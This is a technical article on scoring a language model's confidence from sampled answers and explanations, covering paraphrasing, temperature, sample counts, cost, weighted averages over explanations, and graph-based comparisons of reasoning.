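The weights are there because a paraphrase can change the question. One of the four in the example begins "Is it possible that", which asks whether something could happen, not whether it will. Different answers to different questions don't show how confident the model is in either. A developer should therefore read a sample of the paraphrases before trusting the score. Gao and colleagues also tried two milder changes: adding punctuation or spaces around the question, and slightly altering the system message (the general instructions that precede a user's question). Paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of their tests.

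Across five models from OpenAI and Google and four sets of questions, SPUQ cut expected calibration error by about half on average compared with the baselines. The improvement wasn't due to paraphrasing alone, because SPUQ also varied the temperature and used the settings that gave the lowest calibration error on 30 labelled examples. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

A later comparison by Wang and Zhang found a smaller advantage. They ran SPUQ with the original question and four rewordings, on four models and three sets of open questions. Its average AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy computed from five responses to an unchanged prompt, and 0.783 for the best method that used an unchanged prompt. The methods also differ in how they compare answers, so these results don't isolate the effect of rewording. Still, they suggest that rewording the question does more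 to lower scores that are too high than to improve how the scores rank answers.

If a model's answers depend on the prompt's wording, sampling ten paraphrases once each gives a more precise average than sampling two paraphrases five times each, because samples from the same paraphrase share the effect of its wording. Paraphrasing also helps with models that ignore or reject a temperature setting. It won't remove a misleading cue such as "I'm fairly sure it's B", though, if the paraphrases keep its meaning.

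### Temperature

Temperature works by dividing the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1. This rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature therefore changes how confident the samples look, even though the model's weights stay the same.

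*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a test of one forecasting model at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. As the temperature rose, answer agreement fell from 66% to 30%, and the average number of distinct answers per question grew from 1.86 to 3.50. Yet the accuracy of individual responses stayed close to 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, and the model's stated confidence stayed near 50%. Above 1.6 the model began to produce malformed output, and by 2.0 accuracy had dropped to 33%.

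The level of answer agreement depends partly on the sampling temperature, which the developer picks. Agreement was far above accuracy at a temperature of 0.2 and slightly below it at 2.0. At some temperature in between, the two must be equal, and a score computed there would look well calibrated on average without being any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This also helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced calibration error. Their models were overconfident, and more random sampling lowers agreement. If a model's scores were already too low, raising the temperature would make calibration worse.

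Published agreement scores are hard to compare because studies sample at different temperatures. Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4 and Wang and Zhang at 1.0. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used 0.7. An agreement score of 0.8 therefore means something different in each study, and a developer who changes the temperature has to recalibrate the score on labelled answers.

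The effect on ranking is less clear. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes a trade-off for GPT-3.5 between accuracy and what it calls calibration, measured by AUROC. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that majority voting with a 7-billion-parameter maths model became less accurate at high temperatures because the samples gave a less precise estimate of each answer's share.

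*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tests a different signal. It samples several completions from each step of a chain of thought and checks whether their entropy falls steadily from step to step. Chains with a steady fall were right more often than the others, by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. The paper explains this variation by saying that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise. But with 300 questions, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the differences between temperatures could easily be chance.

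*SIMBA UQ* (2025) draws samples at several temperatures and compares them all. Gao and colleagues, however, saw no improvement from picking temperatures at random, and found that a consistent increase in temperature worked better. A moderate temperature, kept the same for testing and use, is a reasonable default until a developer has labelled answers showing that another works better.

### How many samples

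Answer agreement is an estimate. If a model would reach an answer on a share *p* of an unlimited number of attempts, the share in *n* independent samples has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If the true agreement is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.18 with five samples and 0.09 with 20. Five samples also allow only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A score of 0.8 from five samples is compatible with a true agreement of 0.6 or 0.95.

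The effect of these errors on ranking depends on how often they put two answers in the wrong order. Suppose the true agreements are 0.8 for one answer and 0.6 for another. Five samples of each put the answers in the right order 64% of the time, tie them 21% and reverse them 14%. With 20 samples of each, the order is right about 89% of the time and wrong about 6%.

A second error arises if the developer uses the same samples to pick the most common answer and to score it. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the true agreement for either is 0.5. But one of them must appear in at least three of five samples, so the more common answer's share is at least 0.6, and it averages 0.69. The developer can avoid this bias by scoring an answer from a separate call, or reduce it by taking more samples.

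| Samples | Possible values of agreement | Standard error at a true agreement of 0.8 | Average share of the winner when two answers are equally likely | Pairs of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 45 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 190 |
| 40 | 41 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 780 |

Small samples have worked better in experiments than these numbers imply. Lyu and colleagues varied the number of samples for GPT-3.5 on four datasets. Brier scores dropped sharply and then levelled off after 15 to 20 samples, except on the robot-planning dataset, and three to five samples were much more reliable than one. Gao and colleagues found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy levelled off at about five paraphrases.

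Arana and colleagues suggest why so few can be enough. They drew five samples for each of 130 prompts from two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, and scored each prompt by the entropy of its answers. Five samples can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so the score has seven possible values. The AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on the model. The entropy was mostly zero for right answers and spread around 0.5 (a four-to-one split) for wrong ones. Most of the information was in whether the samples agreed completely, which five samples can usually show.

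This works when a developer only needs to separate unanimous answers from the rest. It works less well for choosing a threshold within the unanimous group, because every answer there has the same score. That group will be large if the model is accurate, and it will contain the errors the model makes every time.

Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples drawn from one small model, Qwen3-4B. AUROC generally rose with more samples for methods that compare the sampled responses, but fluctuated without a steady gain for methods that average the model's stated confidence. Extra samples should therefore help developers more when they measure answer agreement than when they average stated confidence.

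Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence may take less computation than drawing more samples for either one alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that two samples scored by both measures did better than many more samples scored by only one of them. Agreement alone did worse than stated confidence in these models. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so the finer distinctions come from the stated confidence.

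### What the samples cost

For a question of 100 tokens, a language model might write five explanations of 300 tokens each. A language model then checks each explanation by reading it with the question and writing a 5-token verdict. Over these ten calls, the models read 2,500 tokens and write 1,525. Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes one call, in which it reads 100 tokens and writes about 10, including the answer. If a written token costs five times as much as a read token, writing and checking the explanations costs about 68 times as much as getting the percentage.

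That ratio overstates the advantage of asking for a percentage, because for many questions the model needs to write an explanation anyway to answer well. If the model also writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its percentage in the single call, the ratio falls to about six. The developer can request the explanations in parallel, so the user doesn't wait five times as long.

At a similar price, the developer could also ask for the reasoning and percentage five times and combine the figures. Wang and Zhang did this by grouping answers with the same meaning and averaging the stated confidence in each group. The average AUROC rose from 0.72 with one response to 0.81 with five. An explanation-based score that uses ten calls has to beat 0.81 to justify its cost, because its gain over a single percentage would include the gain from sampling.

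Scores that compare every pair of explanations need more computation as explanations are added, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of explanations. Five explanations form 10 pairs and 20 form 190. Entailment is checked in both directions, so these need 20 and 380 checks. Researchers usually run the checks with a small trained classifier, which uses far less computation per check than a large language model.

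### Long reasoning, whole or in steps

An explanation can be left whole if the score uses only the final answer or if a reviewer reads the explanation from beginning to end. A score that compares reasoning step by step requires a list of steps, which long reasoning rarely provides. Wang and Zhang found the raw steps too long and awkward for two such methods, so they used an extractor from an earlier method, RACE, to rewrite the sampled reasoning as a structured list.

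Short steps suit entailment classifiers and let a developer see where two explanations diverge. But the extractor can also introduce errors. It could drop a hesitation or false start that signalled doubt, or repair a gap in the argument. It can also divide the same reasoning differently each time. For the train journey, one list might have three steps: 20 minutes before ten o'clock, 75 minutes after it, and a total of 95. Another might have only the total. If the score is the share of steps with a match in the other list, only the two totals match, so two of the four steps count and the score is 0.5, although the reasoning is identical.

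A simple check is to run the extractor twice on the same explanation and score the two lists against each other. The score should be close to 1, and any shortfall is noise from the extractor. Another option is to tell the model to write its explanation in separate steps from the start, as Da and colleagues do with their graphs, though this instruction may change how the model reasons.

Sampling at every step multiplies the compute needed. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* drew five completions per step in its main test, so a chain of eight steps would need 40. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of chain was about the same with three, five or ten completions per step, which suggests three would be enough.

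### When the provider hides the reasoning

If a model returns its full reasoning, that text is the best to score, because it comes before the answer and includes the alternatives the model dropped. It takes a lot of work to review because it is long, and a reviewer has to distinguish errors the model later corrected from those it kept.

Answer agreement still works when a model's reasoning is hidden, because each new call produces new reasoning and the developer needs only the final answers. It is therefore the safest choice for these models, although a provider that charges for hidden reasoning may bill thousands of tokens for a ten-token answer.

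Scores that depend on content have to use either the provider's summary or an explanation requested in the reply. The summary is based on reasoning that came before the answer, but differences between five summaries may partly come from how the summarizing model words them, and the provider can change that model without notice. With a requested explanation, the developer controls the length and format and can ask for numbered steps, so no extractor is needed. But this explanation counts as written after the answer, even if it comes first in the reply.

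A developer should request each explanation in a new call. Asking five times in the same conversation why the answer is B will produce five arguments for B, and the final answers will all agree because the developer has told the model what to conclude.

Much of the published evidence concerns models that wrote all their reasoning in the reply. None of the models that Lyu and colleagues or Gao and colleagues tested produced long hidden reasoning first. Wang and Zhang tested one that does, GPT-5-mini, and scored the reasoning in its visible reply. Several methods were worse at ranking its answers than at ranking the other models' answers. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because its wording varies more from sample to sample. Another possible reason is that the model wrote its visible reasoning after reaching a conclusion.

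## Scoring an answer by what its explanations lead to

Answer agreement uses only each explanation's final answer, so an explanation that barely favours one option counts as much as one that rules out all the others, and a bad argument counts as much as a good one. In 2024, Becker and Soatto proposed a score for multiple-choice questions that accounts for both differences.

### A weighted average over explanations

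The method starts from the sum over explanations given earlier for a model that explains before it answers:

p(a | x) = Σ p(a | x, e) × p(e | x)

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses a separate symbol for this total, to keep it apart from the probability the model gives to *a* when it answers at once. Nobody can list every possible explanation, so Becker and Soatto estimate the sum from a sample:

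1. The model writes *N* explanations. Each ends in an answer, which the program discards.
2. In a new call, the model reads the question as a premise and the explanation as a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis is true or false. The probability of "true" is the explanation's weight, wₙ.
3. In another call, the model reads the explanation as an argument to consider, followed by the words "The correct answer is". The program reads the probability of each option's letter as the next token.
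4. The program averages those probabilities, using the weights:

p̂(a | x) = Σ wₙ × p(a | x, eₙ) / Σ wₙ

Answer agreement is a special case of this formula. If every weight is 1, and every explanation gives probability 1 to the answer it ends in and 0 to the others, the result is the fraction of the *N* explanations that end in *a*.

Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and give option A probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.05. These figures are invented. The score for A is (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05) / 1.9, or 0.75. Changing either part of the method changes the score:

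| | Equal weights | Entailment weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each explanation casts one vote | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Each explanation divides its support | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Voting rounds the second explanation's 0.70 for A up to 1, so dividing the support instead lowers A's score. Weighting the explanations by their ratings raises A's score because the only explanation against A has the lowest rating.

An explanation's influence depends on both its weight and how often the model writes it. If a model writes an unsound explanation with a weight of 0.2 in eight of ten samples, and a sound one with a weight of 0.9 in the other two, the totals are 1.6 and 1.8. The sound explanation then gets 53% of the total, up from 20% without the weights. In Bayesian terms, the sampling frequency acts as the prior and the weight as the likelihood.

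Dividing by the sum of the weights also discards how large they are overall. Weights of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.02 would give the same 0.75, although the model has rated all three explanations as probably false. An answer can therefore get a high score even when every explanation for it is poor, if they agree. A developer could keep the average rating as a second warning signal.

### Choosing the weights

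Each explanation could be weighted by the probability of its own text, which needs no extra model call. Becker and Soatto tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, by having GPT-3.5 write explanations for answers known to be right or wrong. The average token log-probability was slightly higher for the right answers, but the two distributions overlapped so much that it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The entailment ratings also overlapped, but some of the explanations for wrong answers formed a distinct tail, which a weighted average can count less.

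Likelihood does badly partly because averaging over many routine tokens hides doubt about the few that state the important fact. When the answer repeats a popular misconception, even those few may have high probabilities, because the false statement is common in text. The rating can respond to one false step because it is a judgement of the whole explanation.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had already found that weighting votes by the probability of each solution did not improve accuracy. When Google's PaLM-540B solved grade-school maths problems, choosing answers by a vote weighted by length-normalised probability gave an accuracy of 74.1%, against 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The model assigned similar normalised probabilities to its solutions, so the weights barely differed. Without length normalisation,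 the weighted vote's accuracy fell to 59.9%.

The wording of the rating question matters. Becker and Soatto also asked GPT-3.5 whether an explanation was the most likely one, and whether it completely described the question. Neither rating separated explanations for right answers from those for wrong ones. They showed this on MMLU, a collection of exams, and not on TruthfulQA, so the choice of questions may partly explain the result.

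Becker and Soatto took their entailment prompt from *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024), in which Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues tested how well language models judge whether one text supports another. GPT-4 had an average macro-F1 of 0.79 and GPT-3.5 had 0.72. (Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the "supported" and "not supported" classes, and its maximum is 1.) When Sanyal and colleagues tested explanations, they used the explanation as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. Becker and Soatto use the question as the premise and the explanation as the hypothesis, so those results don't show how well the models do this task.

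The reversed task is also odd, because a useful explanation usually adds facts that the question doesn't contain, and the question can't strictly entail those. The rating is probably closer to a general judgement of whether the explanation is plausible for that question.

Because the formula normalises the weights, they help only if they distinguish between explanations for the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, measured this directly. They drew 30 responses per question from nine open models on four datasets, and had each model rate its own responses. They then took pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had the higher rating:

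| Weight | Right response rated higher | Plain votes needed to match ten weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 62.3% | 18.6 |
| Length-normalised probability of the response | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Stated label, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 11.1 |

P(True) was the best of the four weights, but likelihood was nearly as good, so the overlap on TruthfulQA may make likelihood look worse than it is elsewhere. The 0-or-1 label was the worst weight, although after rescaling it had the lowest calibration error, at 0.005. A score that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one can be perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for weighting because all the answers to a question get the same value.

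Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that P(True) values tend to be close together, so they increased the differences before voting. Becker and Soatto use their ratings without this adjustment. If the weights in the worked example were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the score for A would be 0.58, hardly different from the 0.57 with equal weights.

### Results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Becker and Soatto tested late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Besides TruthfulQA, they used CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MedQA (medical exams), and the professional law and conceptual physics questions from MMLU. They took up to 250 questions per dataset for GPT-3.5 and 100 for GPT-4, and drew five explanations per question at a temperature of 0.7. One variant of the method used a plain request for an explanation and an answer. The other used a prompt that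 told the model to think step by step. The averages over the five datasets were:

| Score | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, GPT-4 | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 0.610 | 0.671 | 0.266 | 0.144 |
| Stated confidence in five guesses | 0.619 | 0.731 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Token probability | 0.742 | 0.797 | 0.304 | 0.144 |
| Answer agreement | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.150 | 0.137 |
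| Weighted average, plain prompt | 0.800 | 0.859 | 0.189 | 0.139 |
| Weighted average, step-by-step prompt | 0.802 | 0.852 | 0.176 | 0.138 |

On GPT-3.5, the better variant beat answer agreement by only 0.013 in AUROC. That difference could be chance, since by a standard approximation an average over this many questions has a standard error of about 0.01. The gap on GPT-4 was larger, at 0.058, but the test sets were smaller. GPT-4 got only about eight of the 100 physics questions and 15 of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, so the AUROC on a single dataset has a standard error of 0.05 or more.

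Becker and Soatto suggest that the method helps less on short, simple questions. GPT-3.5's results fit this, since the step-by-step variant gained most on law and scored lower than answer agreement on physics, but GPT-4's results don't. With the plain prompt, nearly all of GPT-4's gain came from CommonsenseQA (0.875 against 0.734) and TruthfulQA (0.948 against 0.794), where questions average 151 and 329 characters. On law, where they average 1,233, the difference was 0.014, and on medicine and physics answer agreement scored slightly higher.

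Another possible explanation is that answer agreement produces ties. It gives the same score to every answer on which all five samples agree. The weighted average can still rank these answers, because one set of explanations might give the chosen option a probability of 0.99 and another 0.80. This advantage should be greater for GPT-4, which was right more often.

To compare the methods fairly, Becker and Soatto applied them all to the model's default answer, which it gave at a temperature of 0 without reasoning first. GPT-3.5's default answers in physics were right 57% of the time, while the option with the highest weighted average was right 72% of the time. Part of the score's success therefore came from giving low confidence to default answers that changed once the model reasoned. Answer agreement had the same advantage in the test, but token probability didn't. A developer who returns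 the reasoned answer has already used that information, and may see a lower AUROC.

Calibration did not improve. On GPT-4, all six methods had similar calibration errors, and on GPT-3.5 both variants did worse than answer agreement. Becker and Soatto object that calibration error is misleading because it assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions. That is a good reason not to rely on a low calibration error, but it doesn't explain why answer agreement did better on the same questions with GPT-3.5.

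When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and explained afterwards, average AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.766 and calibration error rose from 0.189 to 0.249. Becker and Soatto also tested their own version of "Think Twice" on GPT-3.5, which puts the explanations for all the options into one prompt and asks for stated probabilities. It ranked answers less well than averaging separate judgements did, with an average AUROC of only 0.666, but its probabilities were more realistic, with a calibration error of 0.130, lower than that of any method in the table.

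### Which part of the method did the work

Becker and Soatto tested the two parts of the method separately on GPT-3.5. One version kept the entailment weights but had each explanation cast a single vote. The other divided each explanation's support among the options but gave all explanations equal weight. The AUROC results were:

| Dataset | Weighted votes | Equal-weight average | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
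| CommonsenseQA | 0.708 | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| MedQA | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Law | 0.733 | 0.774 | 0.792 |
| Physics | 0.812 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.805 | 0.811 |

The full method scores only 0.006 higher than the equal-weight average, and even that difference is doubtful. The full method's results match those of the step-by-step variant in the main experiment for law, but those of the plain variant in the other four rows. The plain variant's AUROC on law was only 0.736. Using that figure instead of 0.792 lowers the full method's average to 0.800, below the 0.805 for equal weights. The substitution would be unfair if the whole law row used the step-by-step prompt, but that is unclear from the paper. Without law, the averages are 0.816 for the full method and 0.813 for equal weights.

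The weights didn't improve voting either. Weighted votes averaged 0.767, compared with 0.789 for plain answer agreement in the main experiment, and did worse on four of the five datasets. The best evidence for the weights is from MedQA, where they raised AUROC by 0.020 and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve from 0.735 to 0.784.

Most of the improvement over voting therefore seems to come from reading the option probabilities after each explanation. The coverage argument, however, requires sound explanations to count for more than unsound ones, and the experiment gives little evidence that GPT-3.5's ratings produced useful weights. A better judge might produce more useful ones, so the experiment doesn't refute the argument.

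### Replacing the token probabilities

The method still uses token probabilities, but it takes them after each explanation instead of after the question alone. In its original form, it also uses them for the rating. A developer whose provider withholds token probabilities can estimate the option probabilities and the rating by repeated sampling. For the option probabilities, the developer gives the model the question and one explanation, asks for a letter several times, and uses the share of replies that name each option. For the rating, the developer repeats the rating question and uses the share of replies that say "true".

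When explanations are weighted equally, averaging the answer's token probabilities gives a less noisy estimate than counting votes. An answer sampled after an explanation is a random draw from p(a | x, e), so both methods have the same expected value if the prompt and temperature are the same, but sampling the answer adds noise. Suppose a model writes the three kinds of explanation from the worked example equally often. With five explanations, the standard error is 0.22 for votes and 0.17 for averaged probabilities, and it would take eight or nine votes to match the average of five probabilities. The benefit disappears if each explanation states its conclusion so plainly that the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

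Sampling ten letters after each of the five explanations would reduce the standard error to 0.18. Drawing five more explanations, for ten in total with one answer each, would reduce it to 0.16. At the token counts and prices in the earlier cost example, the 50 short calls cost about two and a half times as much as the five extra explanations, though reusing the stored prompt would narrow the gap. Without token probabilities, a developer will usually do better to draw more explanations and count their answers, which is ordinary answer agreement.

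Neither averaging nor extra samples can correct a mistake that most of the explanations share. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* divides the expected squared error of answer agreement into two parts:

p(1 − p) / n + (p − c)²

Here *p* is again the true agreement, *n* is the number of samples, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Larger samples shrink only the first part. If 90% of a model's explanations lead to a wrong answer, the second part stays at 0.81. Weights that give those explanations less influence could reduce it, so weighting is worth pursuing despite the weak results on GPT-3.5.

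But weights taken from text may be less informative. Sanyal and colleagues couldn't get GPT-4's token probabilities, so they used only its yes-or-no label. In the worked example, a label would keep the first two explanations and drop the third, for a score of 0.83. In the experiments of Taubenfeld and colleagues, a written label was only slightly better than chance at picking the right response to a question. A separate model trained as a judge may do better. Sanyal and colleagues trained a smaller open model this way and used it to remove unsupported explanations before a vote, which raised accuracy by 6% on average over three multiple-choice datasets.

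The third step requires the model to choose a letter immediately after reading the explanation, which some reasoning models can't do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, always reasons before it replies, so new hidden reasoning would come between the explanation and the letter. The developer would then be measuring which answer the new reasoning leads to, with the old explanation as a hint.

### Open-ended answers

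Becker and Soatto left open-ended questions, which have no list of answer options, to later work. An answer to such a question can take many tokens and be worded in many ways. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It chooses answers by averaging over sampled reasoning, which requires the probability of the complete answer sequence after each piece of reasoning.

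A developer can avoid this by grouping the final answers by meaning and adding up the weights in each group. If explanations with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 end in "5 cents" and "$0.05", and one with a weight of 0.2 ends in "10 cents", then "5 cents" scores 1.7/1.9, or 0.89. This is the weighted vote from the ablation, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the original method. The developer could instead turn the sampled answers into lettered options, add "none of these", and apply the original method, but the list would still omit any answer that no explanation reached.

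Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, extend the vote without using token probabilities. They join the steps of all the explanations into a graph, link steps from different explanations that mean the same thing, and count the distinct paths from the question to each answer. Suppose two explanations reach A in two steps each and a third reaches B. If the first steps of the two explanations for A mean the same thing, a path can cross from one explanation to the other, which makes four paths to A and one to B. A then scores 4/5, or 0.80, compared with 2/3, or 0.67, in a vote.

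On 500 competition maths problems, a version that gives more weight to shared steps had an AUROC of 0.815 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.753 for answer agreement. Zhang and colleagues treat each shared step as further support. That is reasonable if the model reached the step independently each time, but it raises the score of an answer whose explanations all repeat one mistake. Wang and Zhang include this approach in their catalogue of black-box methods but leave out Becker and Soatto's.

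A more recent method again uses the probability of an answer given its explanation, but needs only one explanation. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason through a maths problem and answer it. They then return to the point just before the first answer, add "The final answer is" to the reasoning, and have the model write a short answer again. If the reasoning firmly supports the first answer, the second should match it. Across five maths benchmarks and six open models, the two answers matched for 87.6% of the right responses and 24.7% of the wrong ones. If an answer had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, a match would raise that to 78%, and a mismatch would lower it to 14%.

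Those rates are pooled across datasets, and the individual rates differ widely. On the Minerva benchmark, Qwen3-8B was right 30.7% of the time, but its two answers matched 67.4% of the time. Even if every right answer matched, at least 53% of the wrong ones must have matched too. A match on Minerva could therefore raise a 50% chance that an answer is right to at most about 65%.

Checking for a match alone gave an average AUROC of 0.751, close to the 0.765 for answer agreement between two full samples, with far less computation. Yu and colleagues then added the token probabilities of the second answer and the pattern of token probabilities along the reasoning, and trained a small classifier on labelled responses to combine them. This raised AUROC to 0.894, compared with 0.878 for answer agreement over eight samples. A classifier trained in the same way on features of the eight samples, which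 is a fairer comparison, reached 0.871. Combining the new score with the eight samples gave 0.916.

The re-asked answer can also help when every sample agrees. Yu and colleagues counted 7,485 responses where all eight samples gave the same answer, and 243 of them were wrong. Answer agreement gives all of these the same score, but the second answer and its probabilities still vary. The method requires access to the full reasoning and the ability to continue from it, which closed providers often don't allow. Yu and colleagues limit their main claims to maths problems with checkable answers, and report mixed results on other subjects.

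## Comparing explanations with one another

The scores in the previous section all start from the answers that explanations reach. Another group ignores the answers and measures how similar the explanations are to one another. These scores assume that a model with settled reasons will give similar ones each time. In principle, they could capture differences that answer agreement misses, because explanations can vary even when every sample reaches the same answer and agreement is 1.

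### Matching steps

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) was one of the first attempts to score explanations instead of answers. The experiments used InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 100 questions from each of five datasets. Three datasets contain maths word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv), and two test common sense (StrategyQA and a set of sentences about sport that may or may not be plausible).

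The first measure is the model's stated confidence in its own explanation. The model either gave every word of the question an importance score and stated its confidence in those scores, or gave a confidence percentage for each step of its reasoning. The average confidence was 94.46%, and many values were close to 100%, so they are of little use for ranking. In the paper's example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the model has to work out how many Steven has. The model states 100% confidence in an explanation that gives all the importance to "Jake", "Steven" and "peaches" and none to either number.

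The second measure compares explanations. Tanneru and colleagues collected them either by putting ten paraphrases of the question to the model or by sampling five responses to the original at a temperature of 1. They then averaged each new explanation's agreement with the original one. For lists of important words, agreement is the share of the top three words that have the same rank in both lists. For chains of thought, they defined chain-of-thought agreement, or CoTA:

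CoTA(A, B) = (steps of A with a match in B + steps of B with a match in A) / (steps in A + steps in B)

Two steps match if a trained classifier judges that each entails the other. Take two explanations of the train journey from 9:40 to 11:15:

| Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|
| 10:00 is 20 minutes after 9:40. | From 9:40 to 10:00 is 20 minutes. |
| 11:15 is 75 minutes after 10:00. | 11:00 is 60 minutes after 10:00. |
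| The journey takes 95 minutes. | With the rest, the journey takes 95 minutes. |
| | So the train takes 95 minutes. |

Two of A's three steps, the first and last, have a match in B, and three of B's four steps, all but the second, have a match in A. The score is (2 + 3) / (3 + 4), or 0.71. B's fourth step only repeats the third. Without it, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67, so repetition alone can raise the score.

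A bigger problem is that CoTA counts every step equally. Two five-step explanations that share their first four steps but reach different answers score 8/10, or 0.80. Two explanations that reach 95 minutes by different sound methods, one adding 20 and 75 minutes and the other subtracting 25 minutes from two hours, match only in their conclusions and score 2/6, or 0.33. A developer who read CoTA as confidence would trust the pair that disagrees about the answer more than the pair that confirms it by separate methods. Wang and Zhang make a similar point about explanation-based methods in general, since valid reasoning can start from different perspectives.

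Tanneru and colleagues report that agreement was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but their significance tests only partially support this. They tested each dataset with both ways of collecting explanations, giving ten comparisons per model. For GPT-3.5, no difference was significant at the 5% level. For InstructGPT, four differences were significant, all on maths problems. On StrategyQA, agreement was slightly lower for right answers in all four comparisons. With 100 questions per dataset, the tests could easily miss a modest effect, but these results are too weak to justify using CoTA as a confidence score.

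### Measuring faithfulness by answering early

Tanneru and colleagues also compared agreement with faithfulness, which they measured with a test called early answering. The researcher gives the model the question with only the first step of its explanation, then with the first two, and so on, and records whether it already gives its final answer. If it does, the later steps were apparently unnecessary. Da and colleagues, who use the same test, write the faithfulness of an explanation with *n* steps as

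F = 1 − (number of the *n* partial explanations that already lead to the final answer) / n

The count includes the complete explanation. If a model reaches its final answer after two of four steps, three of the four versions lead to that answer and F is 0.25. If it needs all four steps, F is 0.75. The maximum is normally 0.75 for four steps and 0.67 for three, so the measure favours longer explanations.

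This test of faithfulness shows whether the model relies on the text of its explanation, but not whether the explanation mentions everything that influenced the answer, such as planted hints, which models often leave out.

The test also has little to do with whether an answer is correct, so a score that tracked F perfectly could rank a wrong answer above a right one. On an easy question, a model may give the right answer without any of its explanation, which makes F 0. On a hard question, it may need all four steps to reach its answer and still be wrong, which makes F 0.75.

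For InstructGPT, Tanneru and colleagues found that agreement between chains of thought rose with faithfulness on four of the five datasets. They measured faithfulness only for each dataset as a whole, so the comparison has five points. It can't show whether explanations with higher agreement are more faithful within a dataset, which is what a developer would need to know.

### Distances between reasoning graphs

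A simple way to compare whole explanations is to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the embeddings. Another is to have a classifier estimate the probability that one explanation entails the other, and use 1 minus that probability as the distance. Da and colleagues include both as baselines. Embeddings can miss a decisive difference. For example, "It is winter in Canada" and "It is summer in Canada" share all but one word and tend to get similar embeddings. An entailment classifier is more likely to separate them, but it has to judge two long texts at once.

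Topo-UQ, a method by Da and colleagues, also compares how the steps depend on one another. It uses the graphs of sub-questions and answers described earlier, where each answer is a node and each sub-question is an edge leading to its answer. Suppose the question is which season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. The sub-questions might be where each country is, how their positions are related, and how the Earth's tilt affects the seasons. The nodes "Australia is in the Southern Hemisphere" and "Canada is in the Northern Hemisphere" both lead to "The countries are in opposite hemispheres", a structure that a plain list of steps doesn't show.

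The developer has the model build several graphs for the same question, then measures the distance between every two graphs:

1. A language model called BERT turns the text of every node and edge into an embedding.
2. An algorithm pairs the nodes of one graph with those of the other, and does the same for edges, to make the total cost as low as possible. Pairing two items costs 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so identical texts cost nothing.
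3. Items without a partner incur a deletion cost.
4. The sum of all these costs is the graph edit distance.

The deletion cost in the final version of the paper is

½ × (highest similarity to any node in the other graph + 1 − average similarity to the other nodes in its own graph)

Suppose one explanation has an extra step whose average similarity to the rest of its own graph is 0.5. Deleting that step adds 0.70 to the distance between the graphs if its nearest counterpart in the other graph has a similarity of 0.9, but only 0.35 if the nearest has a similarity of 0.2. Da and colleagues reason that deleting a step with a close counterpart loses useful information about how the graphs correspond. This seems backwards for estimating uncertainty, because a near-duplicate adds twice as much distance as a step unlike anything in the other explanation.

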